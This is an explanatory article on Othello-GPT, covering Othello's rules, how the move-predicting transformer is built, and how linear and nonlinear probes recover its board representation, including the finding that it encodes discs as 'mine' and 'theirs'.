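# Board-State Representations in Othello-Playing Sequence Models

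## Othello, the move-prediction task and the model

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It is a transformer, the kind of network that underlies large language models, and was trained only on lists of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They found that the network's internal activity encodes the board position, which it never receives as input, and that editing this encoding changes the moves it predicts. Othello-GPT has since become a common test case in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

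Li and colleagues built the model to study a dispute about language models. A network trained only to predict the next word might succeed by storing a long list of correlations, which critics call surface statistics, or it might develop some model of the process that produces the text. This is hard to settle with ordinary language because nobody can write down the full state of the world that a text describes, but the full state of a board game is easy to record. The idea came from earlier work on chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) had shown that transformers trained solely on move sequences can learn to track the pieces and predict legal moves.

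### The rules, with a worked position

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules* require each move to bracket "in an unbroken line one or more discs" of the opponent's between the new disc and another of the same colour. The line may run horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The player then turns over the bracketed discs in every direction. Players must move if they can, and otherwise forfeit the turn. When neither side can move, the game ends and the colour with more discs wins.

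Black moves first, from a fixed position with four discs in the centre. In the coordinates of Li and colleagues, letters name the rows from top to bottom and numbers name the columns. Black starts on D4 and E5, White on D5 and E4. (The sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* starts from the mirror image of this position, which makes no difference to play.)

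Suppose Black opens with C5. Directly below C5 is the white disc on D5, and below that the black disc on E5, so D5 is trapped and turns black. Black now holds C5, D4, D5 and E5. White has only E4 left, and any white reply must use that disc as the far end of its bracket. The middle of the board looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | empty | legal for White | Black | legal for White |
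| **D** | empty | Black | Black | empty |
| **E** | empty | White | Black | legal for White |
| **F** | empty | empty | empty | empty |

Playing C4 traps the black disc on D4, C6 traps the one on D5 diagonally, and E6 traps the one on E5. No other move is legal. D6, for instance, is next to the black disc on D5, but the line continues through the black disc on D4 to an empty square, so there is no white disc at the far end to trap them.

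The test for a legal move therefore has a simple logical form. Write *s* for the candidate square and *s* + *d*, *s* + 2*d* and so on for the squares that follow it in direction *d*. Then

$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\ \bigvee_{k \ge 1} \Big[\text{opp}(s+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{opp}(s+kd) \wedge \text{own}(s+(k+1)d)\Big]$$

where "opp" means that the square holds an opponent's disc and "own" that it holds a disc of the player about to move. Along any one line the conditions join by AND: one or more opposing discs, and then one's own. Across the eight directions they join by OR, since a single bracket is enough. If White answers C5 with C4, Black can play E3, which traps E4 along the row and D4 along a diagonal. Remove either bracket and E3 is still legal.

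Discs never move or leave the board, but they often change colour, including at a distance from the square just played. After Black plays C5 and turns D5 from white to black, White can take D5 back with C6, and Black can retake it with D6. D5 changes colour on each of these three moves, though neither player places a disc there.

### Games as sentences

Li and colleagues made games look like text by giving each of the 60 playable squares its own token, the unit that a language model reads and predicts. The four central squares need no tokens because discs fill them from the start. For example, A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58. A game is then a sequence of at most 60 tokens, which might begin C5, C6, D6.

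These tokens are only labels, so the input does not indicate that there is a board, that C4 lies below B4, or that discs have colours and flip. The list also does not state whose move it is, and the vocabulary has no token for a forfeited turn. Li and colleagues trained a synthetic model on 20 million games of random legal moves and a championship model on games between human players. Most of the research concerns the synthetic model.

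The network is trained to predict the next move. For each partial game it outputs a probability for every token, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next move. The data don't label moves as legal or illegal, but they carry that information indirectly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes the moves in the random games as uniform choices among the legal ones. On such data, a network minimizes its average loss by dividing its probability evenly among the legal moves and giving none to the rest. After the opening move C5, it would give a third each to C4, C6 and E6, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. Spreading the probability evenly over all 60 tokens would give a loss of ln 60, or about 4.09.

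Othello-GPT is trained to predict moves, not to win. It has no rules built in, and when it trains on random games, there is no strategy for it to learn. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has the rules built in and is trained to find strong moves.

### The network

Othello-GPT has eight blocks with eight attention heads each, and it represents each position in the move list as a vector of 512 numbers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the model's size as 25 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

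Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, offer a helpful way to think about such a network. Each position in the list has its own residual stream, the 512-number vector, which serves as a channel between the parts of the network. It begins as a learned vector for the move at that position, combined with one for the position's place in the list. Each block then reads from the stream and adds something to it, in two steps:

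$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Att in the first step stands for the attention heads, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each head computes a short "value" vector from the residual stream at each position, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. The weights depend on how well the current position matches each source position. A causal mask restricts the sources to the current and earlier moves.

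The second step is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. The nonlinear function lets a neuron respond to a pattern, such as several facts holding at once, which a weighted sum alone cannot do. Elhage and colleagues give four neurons per residual-stream dimension as the typical ratio, which makes 2,048 neurons per block for Othello-GPT. This count fits the model's published size, since eight blocks with about 1 million attention weights and 2.1 million MLP weights each have roughly 25 million weights in total. Blocks are numbered 0 to 7, and the label L1N421 means neuron 421 in block 1.

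After block 7, a final layer called the unembedding converts the residual stream at the latest move into one score for each token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

Every part of the model only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of what the earlier parts added. Nanda and colleagues point out that any weighted sum of the stream's values therefore splits into contributions from individual heads and neurons, which lets researchers trace where it came from.

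### Eight blocks for sixty moves

A person following a game from a spoken list of moves would keep a board and update it after each move. The new state is a function of the old state and the latest move, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, m_t)$, and a short program can apply this function in a loop for as long as the game lasts. A transformer cannot run this loop because of the order in which it performs its computations.

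All positions in the list go through block 0, then all go through block 1, and so on. A head in block 5 can therefore read only what blocks 0 to 4 wrote at earlier moves. If the finished board after move 10 is in the residual stream after block 4, the first block that could use it to derive the board after move 11 is block 5. The board after move 12 could then be derived in block 6 at the earliest, and the board after move 13 in block 7, the last block. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) states the limit in general form. If each state depends on the one before, each must lie deeper in the stack than its predecessor, until no layers remain. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues put the requirement at 60 layers, one for every move of a full-length game.

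Generating a game move by move does not help the model track the board, because each prediction adds only the name of a square to the input, not the model's internal representation of the board. Language models can avoid this problem by writing out intermediate results and using them as input, as in chain-of-thought reasoning. Othello-GPT cannot do this because its vocabulary consists of 60 tokens, each naming a square, so it has no way to write down which discs are black.

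So the model cannot track the board as a person does for more than a few moves, but it may still be able to compute the position another way. Mozer and colleagues note that a chain of updates can sometimes be replaced by a single function of the starting state and all the inputs, $s_t = g(s_0, m_1, \dots, m_t)$, which a network may be able to compute in parallel. Whether a square is occupied is easy to compute, because the model only has to check whether the square's token has occurred in the list. Colour is much harder, because a flip can depend on earlier flips. In the line C5, C6, D6, the last move flips D5 only because C6 had turned it white, and C6 could do that only because C5 had turned it black. Mozer and colleagues also cite a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that for some tracking problems the depth a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the input length.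 They add that the proof establishes that suitable networks exist but leaves open whether training would find one.

### Legal moves in unfamiliar games

Li and colleagues tested the trained synthetic model on games held out from training. For each partial game, they took the move with the highest probability and checked whether it was legal. It was illegal 0.01% of the time, or about one illegal move in 170 full-length games. An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time. The trained championship model made more errors than the trained synthetic model.

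The measure is lenient because it is based only on the network's top choice. A network could score perfectly while missing most of the legal moves in every position. Still, a network relying on a few crude regularities would be unlikely to pick a legal move almost every time, at all stages of random games.

The network is unlikely to have simply memorized its training games, because Othello has so many possible games. Common estimates put the game tree at around 10^58 lines of play, far more than the 20 million games in the training set, and a random game soon departs from all of them. Li and colleagues also tested for memorization directly by generating another 20 million random games and leaving out every game that opens with C5. C5 is one of Black's four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%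 on test sequences, none of which it had seen in training.

This rules out recall of whole sequences, but the missing games can still share positions with games in the training set. For example, the sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 end in the same position, and only the one that begins with C5 is absent from the reduced training set. Li and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps, but reply that the network receives only moves and so has no boards to memorise. The reply seems fair. To benefit from the overlap, a network would have to treat two different lists of moves alike because they lead to the same position, which is already partway to tracking the board.

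Partial rules are a more serious worry, because they would still work on games with an opening left out of training. For example, a square that has already been played is never legal again, corners come late, and most empty squares tend to be legal towards the end of a game. Rules this coarse could not reduce the error to 0.02%, since many empty squares are illegal in the middle of a game, and which ones depends on the colours of the discs. A large set of finer rules, each tied to a few squares and a few earlier moves, perhaps could, and a network that relied on them might never represent the complete board. Legality scores cannot distinguish such a network from one that does, so telling them apart requires examining the network's internals.

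### What a probe is

Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations. To train a probe for the square D5, they run Othello-GPT on many games and record the residual stream after a chosen block at each move. An ordinary Othello program determines whether D5 is black, white or empty at each of those moves. The probe learns to predict this from the 512 recorded numbers alone, while Othello-GPT stays unchanged. If the probe also succeeds on games that were not in its own training data, the activations carry information about D5. Repeating this for all 64 squares gives a reading of the whole board, and repeating it for each block shows how the reading changes with depth.

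Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) explains the idea with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves but never sees the board. After many games, it begins to call out legal moves itself. One day the owner of the house finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. In this analogy, probing a model corresponds to looking for the seeds.

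An accurate probe may reveal little about Othello-GPT, because a classifier with enough capacity could in principle extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, and a nonlinear one typically adds a single hidden layer. They also train the same probe on a network with random weights, whose activations retain some information about the moves but reflect no learned computation, and compare the two error rates. A large gap shows that the board can be decoded from the trained network's activations, but the network might still choose its moves by some other means. To test this, researchers can change the board encoded in the activations and check whether the predicted moves change to match.

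## Reading the board with nonlinear probes

Li and colleagues began with linear probes, which label each square black, white or empty from the residual stream *x* at the latest move:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where *W* is a learned 3-by-512 matrix, with one row of weights for each label. Such a probe can only separate the labels with flat boundaries. If the activations for a black D5 and a white D5 interleave in some more complicated way, no choice of *W* will tell them apart.

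Li and colleagues trained separate probes for each block on pairs of activations and true square contents. They trained on four fifths of the pairs and measured errors on the rest. Linear probes did badly on the synthetic model, mislabelling 20.4% of squares, or about 13 per board, even at their best, after block 2. The same kind of probe mislabelled 27% to 29% on a copy of the network with random weights, so training Othello-GPT on 20 million games had made the board only slightly easier for a linear probe to read.

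The next step up in complexity was a probe with one hidden layer:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

Here *W*₂ produces *H* weighted sums of the activations, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *W*₁ combines the results into three scores. The zeroing step lets the probe respond to combinations of conditions, as an MLP neuron does. *H* can be chosen freely. The paper's public code, posted by likenneth in *Othello World*, includes an example with *H* = 64, which gives a probe for one square about 33,000 weights, compared with about 1,500 for a linear probe.

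The probe's hidden layer made a large difference on the trained network and almost none on the random one. The table shows the percentage of squares each kind of probe mislabelled after each block.

| After block | Linear, random weights | Linear, synthetic model | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, synthetic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
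| 2 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

After block 6, the nonlinear probes got about one square per board wrong. Li and colleagues repeated the experiments 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 percentage points, so random variation in training the probes does not explain the gaps.

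Splitting the training and test data by individual pair rather than by game may have inflated the probes' accuracy, because very similar positions from one game could appear in both sets. The effect seems to have been small. Nanda and colleagues tested probes on 1,000 separate games and report up to 98.7% accuracy for nonlinear probes. Linear probes with the same three labels reached about 75%, slightly below the original result.

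They also probed the residual stream before block 0, where it contains only the latest move and its position in the game. The nonlinear probe reached 63.4% accuracy there, barely better than the 61.8% they got by guessing the most likely content of each square at each move number. After block 0, it reached 88.6%. The jump makes sense because the attention heads in block 0 are the first parts of the network that can bring in information from earlier moves.

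The rise in error to 4.6% after the last block is harder to interpret, and Li and colleagues do not explain it. A plausible reason is that the last block's output goes straight to the unembedding, which computes scores for the 60 possible moves and does not require the colour of every disc. The paper's appendix describes probe accuracy as peaking midway through the network, as it often does for grammatical properties in language models. That description fits the championship model better than the synthetic model, where probe accuracy peaks after the seventh of the eight blocks.

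### What guessing would achieve

A baseline for these error rates is a probe that always answers "empty", which is wrong about 53% of the time. Each move fills one square, so the number of empty squares falls from 59 after the first move to 1 after the 59th, with an average of 30 out of 64, or 47%. The paper's main text correctly gives the baseline error rate as 52.95%, but a footnote gives it as 47%, which is the probe's accuracy.

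Discs occupy about 53% of squares on average, so a probe that perfectly distinguished occupied squares from empty ones but guessed colour at random would mislabel half of the discs, or about 26.5% of all squares. The nonlinear probes on the random network have almost exactly this error rate. A different mix of errors could give the same total, but the match suggests that the probes extracted roughly which squares were occupied and very little about colour.

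Whether a square is occupied is easy to decode, and training the network adds information about the discs' colours. Even if all its errors fell on occupied squares, the best nonlinear probe would still get the colour of about 97% of discs right. Under the same assumption, the linear probe would get just over 60% right.

Nanda and colleagues report a much worse random baseline, in which a linear probe was right only 34% to 37% of the time. A probe that always answered "empty" would do better, so their figure is a poor guide to what a random network preserves.

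### Larger probes and recent flips

Li and colleagues also varied the number of hidden units. Accuracy rose with the size of the probe, as one would expect.

In a second analysis, Li and colleagues sorted the test data by how many moves a square had been in its current state. With probes of moderate size, accuracy was lower for squares that had just changed, highest for squares that had held their state for a while, and lower again for those that had held it for a long time. They concluded that the network's representation of a square is uncertain for a period after the square changes, and that the network later loses information about the square's state.

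The first half of this is easy to believe, because a disc that has just flipped is the hardest thing on the board to work out. "Forgetting" is more doubtful. Othello-GPT does not carry one board forward from move to move, so it has no stored board that could fade. Lower accuracy from a moderately sized probe also does not mean that the information is gone, since it may only have become harder to extract.

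### The shape of the probe weights

The probes' weights can also be studied geometrically. In a linear probe, the weights for a square define a direction in activation space, perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary. The final layer of a nonlinear probe can likewise be treated as a linear classifier acting on the hidden units, which gives one vector per square. Li and colleagues reduced the 64 vectors to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then connected the points for neighbouring squares on the board.

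For the trained network, the result looks like a bent version of the board. In The Gradient, Kenneth Li compares it to a cloth draped over a ball. This is striking because the tokens carry no information about which squares are adjacent.

The grid is weaker evidence than it looks. The probes for the random network, which had learned nothing about Othello, also produced a grid, though a somewhat jumbled one. Some of the order must therefore come from the games and the labels. Neighbouring squares tend to fill at similar times and flip together, so their classifiers will tend to resemble each other whatever network they read from. Li and colleagues also suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares, and they leave the question to future study.

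### Could the probe be working out the board itself?

The success of the nonlinear probes again raises the concern that a probe might recover the list of moves and compute the board from it. In language research, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) had already pointed out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Interpreting the probes' success therefore depends on how much of the computation they do themselves.

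Hewitt and Liang showed that this is a practical danger with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, then to predict a label randomly assigned to each word in the vocabulary, which a probe can do only by memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the hidden layer made the probe much better at memorizing but barely improved its accuracy on the real task. The same probe scored 97.1% on an untrained network, so its high accuracy on ELMo was little evidence of what ELMo had learned.

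The random-label task has no obvious equivalent for Othello, because a board position is a property of a whole sequence of moves. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that the task suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to properties of whole sequences. A random network is the more natural control here, and on this test Othello-GPT looks very different from ELMo. After block 6, the same kind of probe mislabelled 26.2% of squares on the random network and 1.7% on the trained one. A probe of this size could not accurately recover the colours of the discs from whatever the random network preserved about the moves. The control also rules out that the probes were merely exploiting regularities in the labels, such as which squares tend to be black late in the game, because those regularities were equally available to the probe on the random network.

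The probe's errors fall with every block up to block 6, which supports the same conclusion. There would be no obvious reason for this if the probe were replaying the game from a stored list of moves. On the random network, the errors barely change with depth.

But the control cannot rule out that the probe itself works out the disc colours. A random network may scramble the moves too thoroughly for a small probe to use, while a trained one might keep them in a more usable form. Or the trained network might compute simpler facts about the game, from which the probe derives the colours in one last step. In that case Othello-GPT would still have done most of the computation, but black and white discs would appear only in the probe's output.

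The control also works only because the probe is small. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network's internal states to the steps of any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm to randomly initialized language models that could not do the algorithm's task. A large enough probe would presumably read the board from a random Othello-GPT too, and the gap between the random and trained models would disappear.

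Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov's review describes some who favour linear probes because a more complex one may infer features that the network never uses. Others argue that the most complex probe available is best because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. A third proposal is to report accuracy over a range of complexities, much as Li and colleagues did when they varied the number of hidden units.

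More recently, Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive the choice of probe family from a principle. They show that if two networks always give the same outputs, then under standard assumptions their final-layer activations differ only by an affine map, meaning a linear transformation plus a shift. A family of probes should therefore not depend on which of these coordinate systems a network uses. They consider families that have a limited number of degrees of freedom and in which adding or scaling probes gives another probe in the family, and they prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this condition. Linear probes are the first-degree case. On this view, the next probes to try would have been second-degree ones, which can also multiply pairs of activations. A ReLU probe like the one used on Othello-GPT does not belong to any of these polynomial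 families.

No probe can show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing, and Li and colleagues then addressed it by editing the activations.

Because linear probes failed on the trained network and nonlinear probes succeeded, the researchers concluded that the representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". That would make Othello-GPT a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions in activation space. However, the researchers had tested linear probes with only one set of labels (black, white and empty), and Nanda and colleagues later traced the failure to that choice.

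## The linear code: my discs and their discs

In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suspected that the probes of Li and colleagues were sorting squares into the wrong categories. The nonlinear probe could recover the board, but its hidden layer might be computing disc colours from simpler facts that the network stored as directions in its activations. After about twenty hours of work, he found that Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear probe can read this almost perfectly.

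### Neurons that fire on alternate moves

Nanda started with activation patching, which involves running a network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copying a single activation from one run into the other, and measuring how much of the difference in output this removes. His inputs were the first 30 moves of a game and the same moves with the last one changed from H1 to G1, which made C1 illegal. Patching had an effect for several neurons, and one of them, L5N1393, restored about 75% of C1's lost score by itself.

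To see what this neuron responds to, Nanda looked at the 1% of positions in 50 games where it was most active. Some had a black disc on D2 and a white one on E3, and others had the reverse. Within a game the neuron fired on alternate moves, which were Black's turns in some games and White's in others. Once Nanda relabelled the discs as the mover's or the opponent's, the two arrangements became one, with an opponent's disc on D2 and one of the mover's on E3. If C1 is empty, the mover can play there and trap the disc on D2, so the neuron detects one of the brackets that can make C1 legal.

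A few other neurons also made sense in these terms but not in terms of black and white. Based on this limited evidence, Nanda trained two linear probes with the old labels, one only on positions with Black to move and the other only on positions with White to move. Both probes read the residual stream after block 6 and were nearly perfect on 100 test games, excluding the first and last five moves, where the network behaved oddly. Each probe also worked fairly well on the other player's turns if its "black" and "white" outputs were swapped. The direction that separated black from white in one probe was almost exactly the negative of the direction in the other.

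### Why a linear probe could not read colour

A little algebra explains both the success of the separate probes and the failure of the single one. For an occupied square, let *s* be the disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. Let *p* be the player to move, +1 for Black and −1 for White. Then

$$m = sp$$

is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). Because *p*² = 1, the relation also runs the other way: *s* = *mp*.

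Suppose a direction in the residual stream carries *m* for a given square. This direction gives the colour on Black's turns, when *s* = *m*, and the opposite direction gives it on White's, when *s* = −*m*. A probe trained on only one player's turns can learn the right sign, which is why Nanda's two probes were nearly negatives of each other. A probe trained on both players' turns has to use one direction for all of them, so using this direction to improve its predictions on Black's turns makes them worse on White's.

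The covariance of *m* and *s* makes the same point:

$$\text{Cov}(m, s) = E[ms] - E[m]\,E[s] = E[p] - E[m]\,E[s]$$

Black and White each have the move about equally often, so E[*p*] is close to zero. If a disc on the square is also as likely to be "mine" on Black's turns as on White's, then E[*s*] = E[*m*] E[*p*], so E[*s*] and the covariance are close to zero too. In that case *m* alone carries almost no information about colour, however strongly the network encodes *m*.

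Giving the linear probe *p* as a second input barely helps. If the four combinations of *m* and *p* are plotted as the corners of a square, the two black cases sit at opposite corners, as do the two white ones, so no straight line separates black from white. This is the exclusive-or problem, which a linear classifier cannot learn. By itself, *p* allows only a crude guess at a disc's colour. The player who has just moved tends to have more discs on the board, so any given disc is slightly more likely to be that player's.

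One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem, since for values of ±1

$$|m + p| - |m - p| = 2mp = 2s$$

and each absolute value is a sum of two ReLU units, |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*). Four hidden units therefore turn "mine or theirs" and "whose turn" into black or white. If an empty square has *m* = 0, the same expression gives 0 for it, so the trick does not confuse empty squares with occupied ones. The probe also needs to find *p* in the activations, but that should be easy, because the stream starts out with a vector for the move's place in the list and odd and even places usually settle whose turn it is.

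Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had learned this exclusive-or, but did not examine a trained probe to check. A second-degree probe, the kind that Lee and Kondor's later argument supports, would have worked equally well, since *mp* is a product of two linear readouts.

The algebra also predicts that the single linear probe should do little better than finding the empty squares and guessing the colours, which gives about 73.5%. Nanda and colleagues' best result, 75.0%, is close to this, though the original probes did somewhat better.

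Chess models show the same pattern. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that earlier linear probes on these models succeeded when the pieces were labelled mine and yours but failed when they were labelled white and black. In the usual chess notation, a full stop follows each move number, just before White's move. If researchers read the activations only at these full stops, *p* is fixed and the two sets of labels coincide.

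### The labels on the worked position

After Black's opening move C5, it is White's turn, so White's only disc, E4, is "mine" and Black's four are "theirs". White plays C4, which turns D4 white. It is now Black's turn, and the labels change as follows.

| Square | Colour before C4 | Label before C4 | Colour after C4 | Label after C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | empty | empty | White | theirs |
| C5 | Black | theirs | Black | mine |
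| D4 | Black | theirs | White | theirs |
| D5 | Black | theirs | Black | mine |
| E4 | White | mine | White | theirs |
| E5 | Black | theirs | Black | mine |

D4 is the only disc that changed colour and the only one that kept its label. The same pattern holds for every ordinary move, because the turn passes and *p* changes sign. Flipping a disc also changes the sign of its *s*, so *m* = *sp* stays the same, while discs that do not flip keep their *s* and their *m* changes sign.

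A person using the labels "mine" and "theirs" to keep a board up to date would find it tedious, because they would have to relabel most of the board after each move. Othello-GPT has no stored board to relabel, so labels that reverse every turn need not take more computation than fixed ones.

Labelling discs as mine and theirs suits the rule for legal moves, which distinguishes the opponent's discs from the mover's own, whoever the mover is. After C5 and C4, Black may play E3 because E4 is theirs and E5 is mine. The same condition would make E3 legal for White if all the colours were reversed. One neuron can therefore detect this bracket on both players' turns, as L5N1393 does for its own bracket. With black and white labels, the network would need two detectors, or one that also took account of the turn. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*,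 make much the same argument and point out that the network, unlike most human players, alternates between the two sides. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), which factors the probes into squares and owners, calls this view of the board "egocentric".

### How accurate the linear probes are

Nanda wrote up the finding with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, who also co-wrote the original Othello-GPT paper. At each depth they trained a single linear probe on both players' turns, now with the labels mine, theirs and empty. They had 3.5 million games for training, but the probes converged after about 100,000 samples. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own network of the same size and ran a similar comparison on it. The table gives the highest accuracy at any depth, as the percentage of squares classified correctly.

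| Method | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mine/theirs/empty | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.7 | – |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| Guess from square and move number | 61.8 | – |

An accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards. The linear colour probe gets 16 squares wrong on each board. Both kinds of linear probe have the same form and number of weights, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the labels.

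It is safest to compare best values, because the columns in the table by Nanda and colleagues seem to be misaligned. The row for the mine/theirs code starts at 90.9% in the column that appears to stand for the residual stream before block 0, which holds far too little information for that accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues report almost the same series, but theirs starts at 90.8% after block 0, rises to 94.8% after block 1, and levels off at 99.5% from block 5 onwards. The series from Nanda and colleagues probably starts after block 0 as well.

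Three labels require only two directions per square, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the softmax output. One direction separates mine from theirs, and the other separates empty from occupied. The 64 squares therefore require 128 directions in a 512-dimensional residual stream. This is a large share, but Othello-GPT models only Othello games, and the board determines which moves are legal.

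### Features as directions

The new result removed an apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. It was stronger evidence than an after-the-fact explanation because it had been predicted. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had earlier discussed the original finding with Wattenberg and predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

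If researchers may change the labels whenever a linear probe fails, almost no result could refute the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem themselves. In their example from physics, a network computes the gravitational force between two bodies, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. One could describe the neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance, but because Newton's law contains the squared distance, one could equally describe it as a linear representation of the quantity the network needs. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer, and warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

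The choice of labels is less free in Othello than this suggests. The rules define a legal move in terms of mine and theirs, and researchers had found evidence for these labels in individual neurons before anyone trained a probe on them. The relabelling also needs no tuning, because the turn alone determines how to relabel all 64 squares. Adding the corresponding directions to the activations changes the predicted moves, and there would be no reason to expect this if the relabelling were arbitrary. The worry is more serious for language models, because nobody has a list of the right features.

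*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The Othello-GPT result is a good example of the weak version. For the strong version, it only removes a counterexample, and others have replaced it. The survey cites recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shapes, and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. It also warns that finding one linear feature does not justify assuming that the next is linear too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well enough to be useful.

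Absolute colour is still a nonlinear function of what Othello-GPT encodes. This could fit the strong version, which covers only features the network uses, because the network does not need absolute colour to predict legal moves. A probe cannot determine whether it uses colour anyway. The Othello case shows that when a linear probe fails and a small nonlinear one succeeds, the network may encode the feature nonlinearly, or the researcher may have probed for a nonlinear combination of two features that it encodes linearly.

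It is less clear why training favours directions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that matrix multiplication makes it easy for each neuron to pick out the linear features it needs, and leave a complete explanation to others. L5N1393 fits this suggestion. Its three conditions, "C1 empty, D2 theirs, E3 mine", are all directions in the stream, so it can test for them together with a single weighted sum and a threshold.

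### A guesser that never flips a disc

High accuracy is impressive only if it is hard to reach by simpler means. Nanda and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline that guesses from the square and move number. A stronger baseline could use much more information without working out which discs flip, which is the hard part of Othello. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurate such a baseline is.

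Garg built three sets of facts about the moves, each including the one before:

1. the move number and the position of the square on the board;
2. whether one of the last four moves was on the square, which player made it, and how far the square lies from the latest move;
3. whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how many moves ago.

The third set amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. In the line C5, C6, D6, for example, D5 flips on every move. The no-flip board keeps the original white disc there, so its D5 is wrong after the first and third moves and right after the second.

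Garg then trained several kinds of classifier to predict each square from these facts and kept the best. The data consisted of eight positions from each of 1,000 random games, and no game appeared in both the training and test sets. Probes on the released Othello-GPT used the same positions. The table gives the percentage of squares that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
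|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 46 | 46 |
| Facts 1 | 62 | 62 |
| Facts 1 and 2 | 66 | 66 |
| Facts 1 to 3, the no-flip board | 80 | 81 |
| Linear probe | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| Probe with a hidden layer allowed | 89.2 | 98.5 |

The first set of facts matches the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues reported, as expected, because it contains the same information. The no-flip board does much better, mostly because it shows which squares are occupied, but on occupied squares alone it is right only about 65% of the time.

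Garg expresses each probe's accuracy *A* as a share of the room left above the guesser's accuracy *F*:

$$U = \frac{A - F}{1 - F}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents a perfect score, which is possible because the moves determine the board. For mine and theirs, the linear probe covers 92% of the distance between the no-flip guesser and a perfect score. For colour, it scores −30%, which is worse than the guesser. This comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, which is linear, while the best guesser is not. But a linear guesser gets 76.2% on colour, which still beats the probe.

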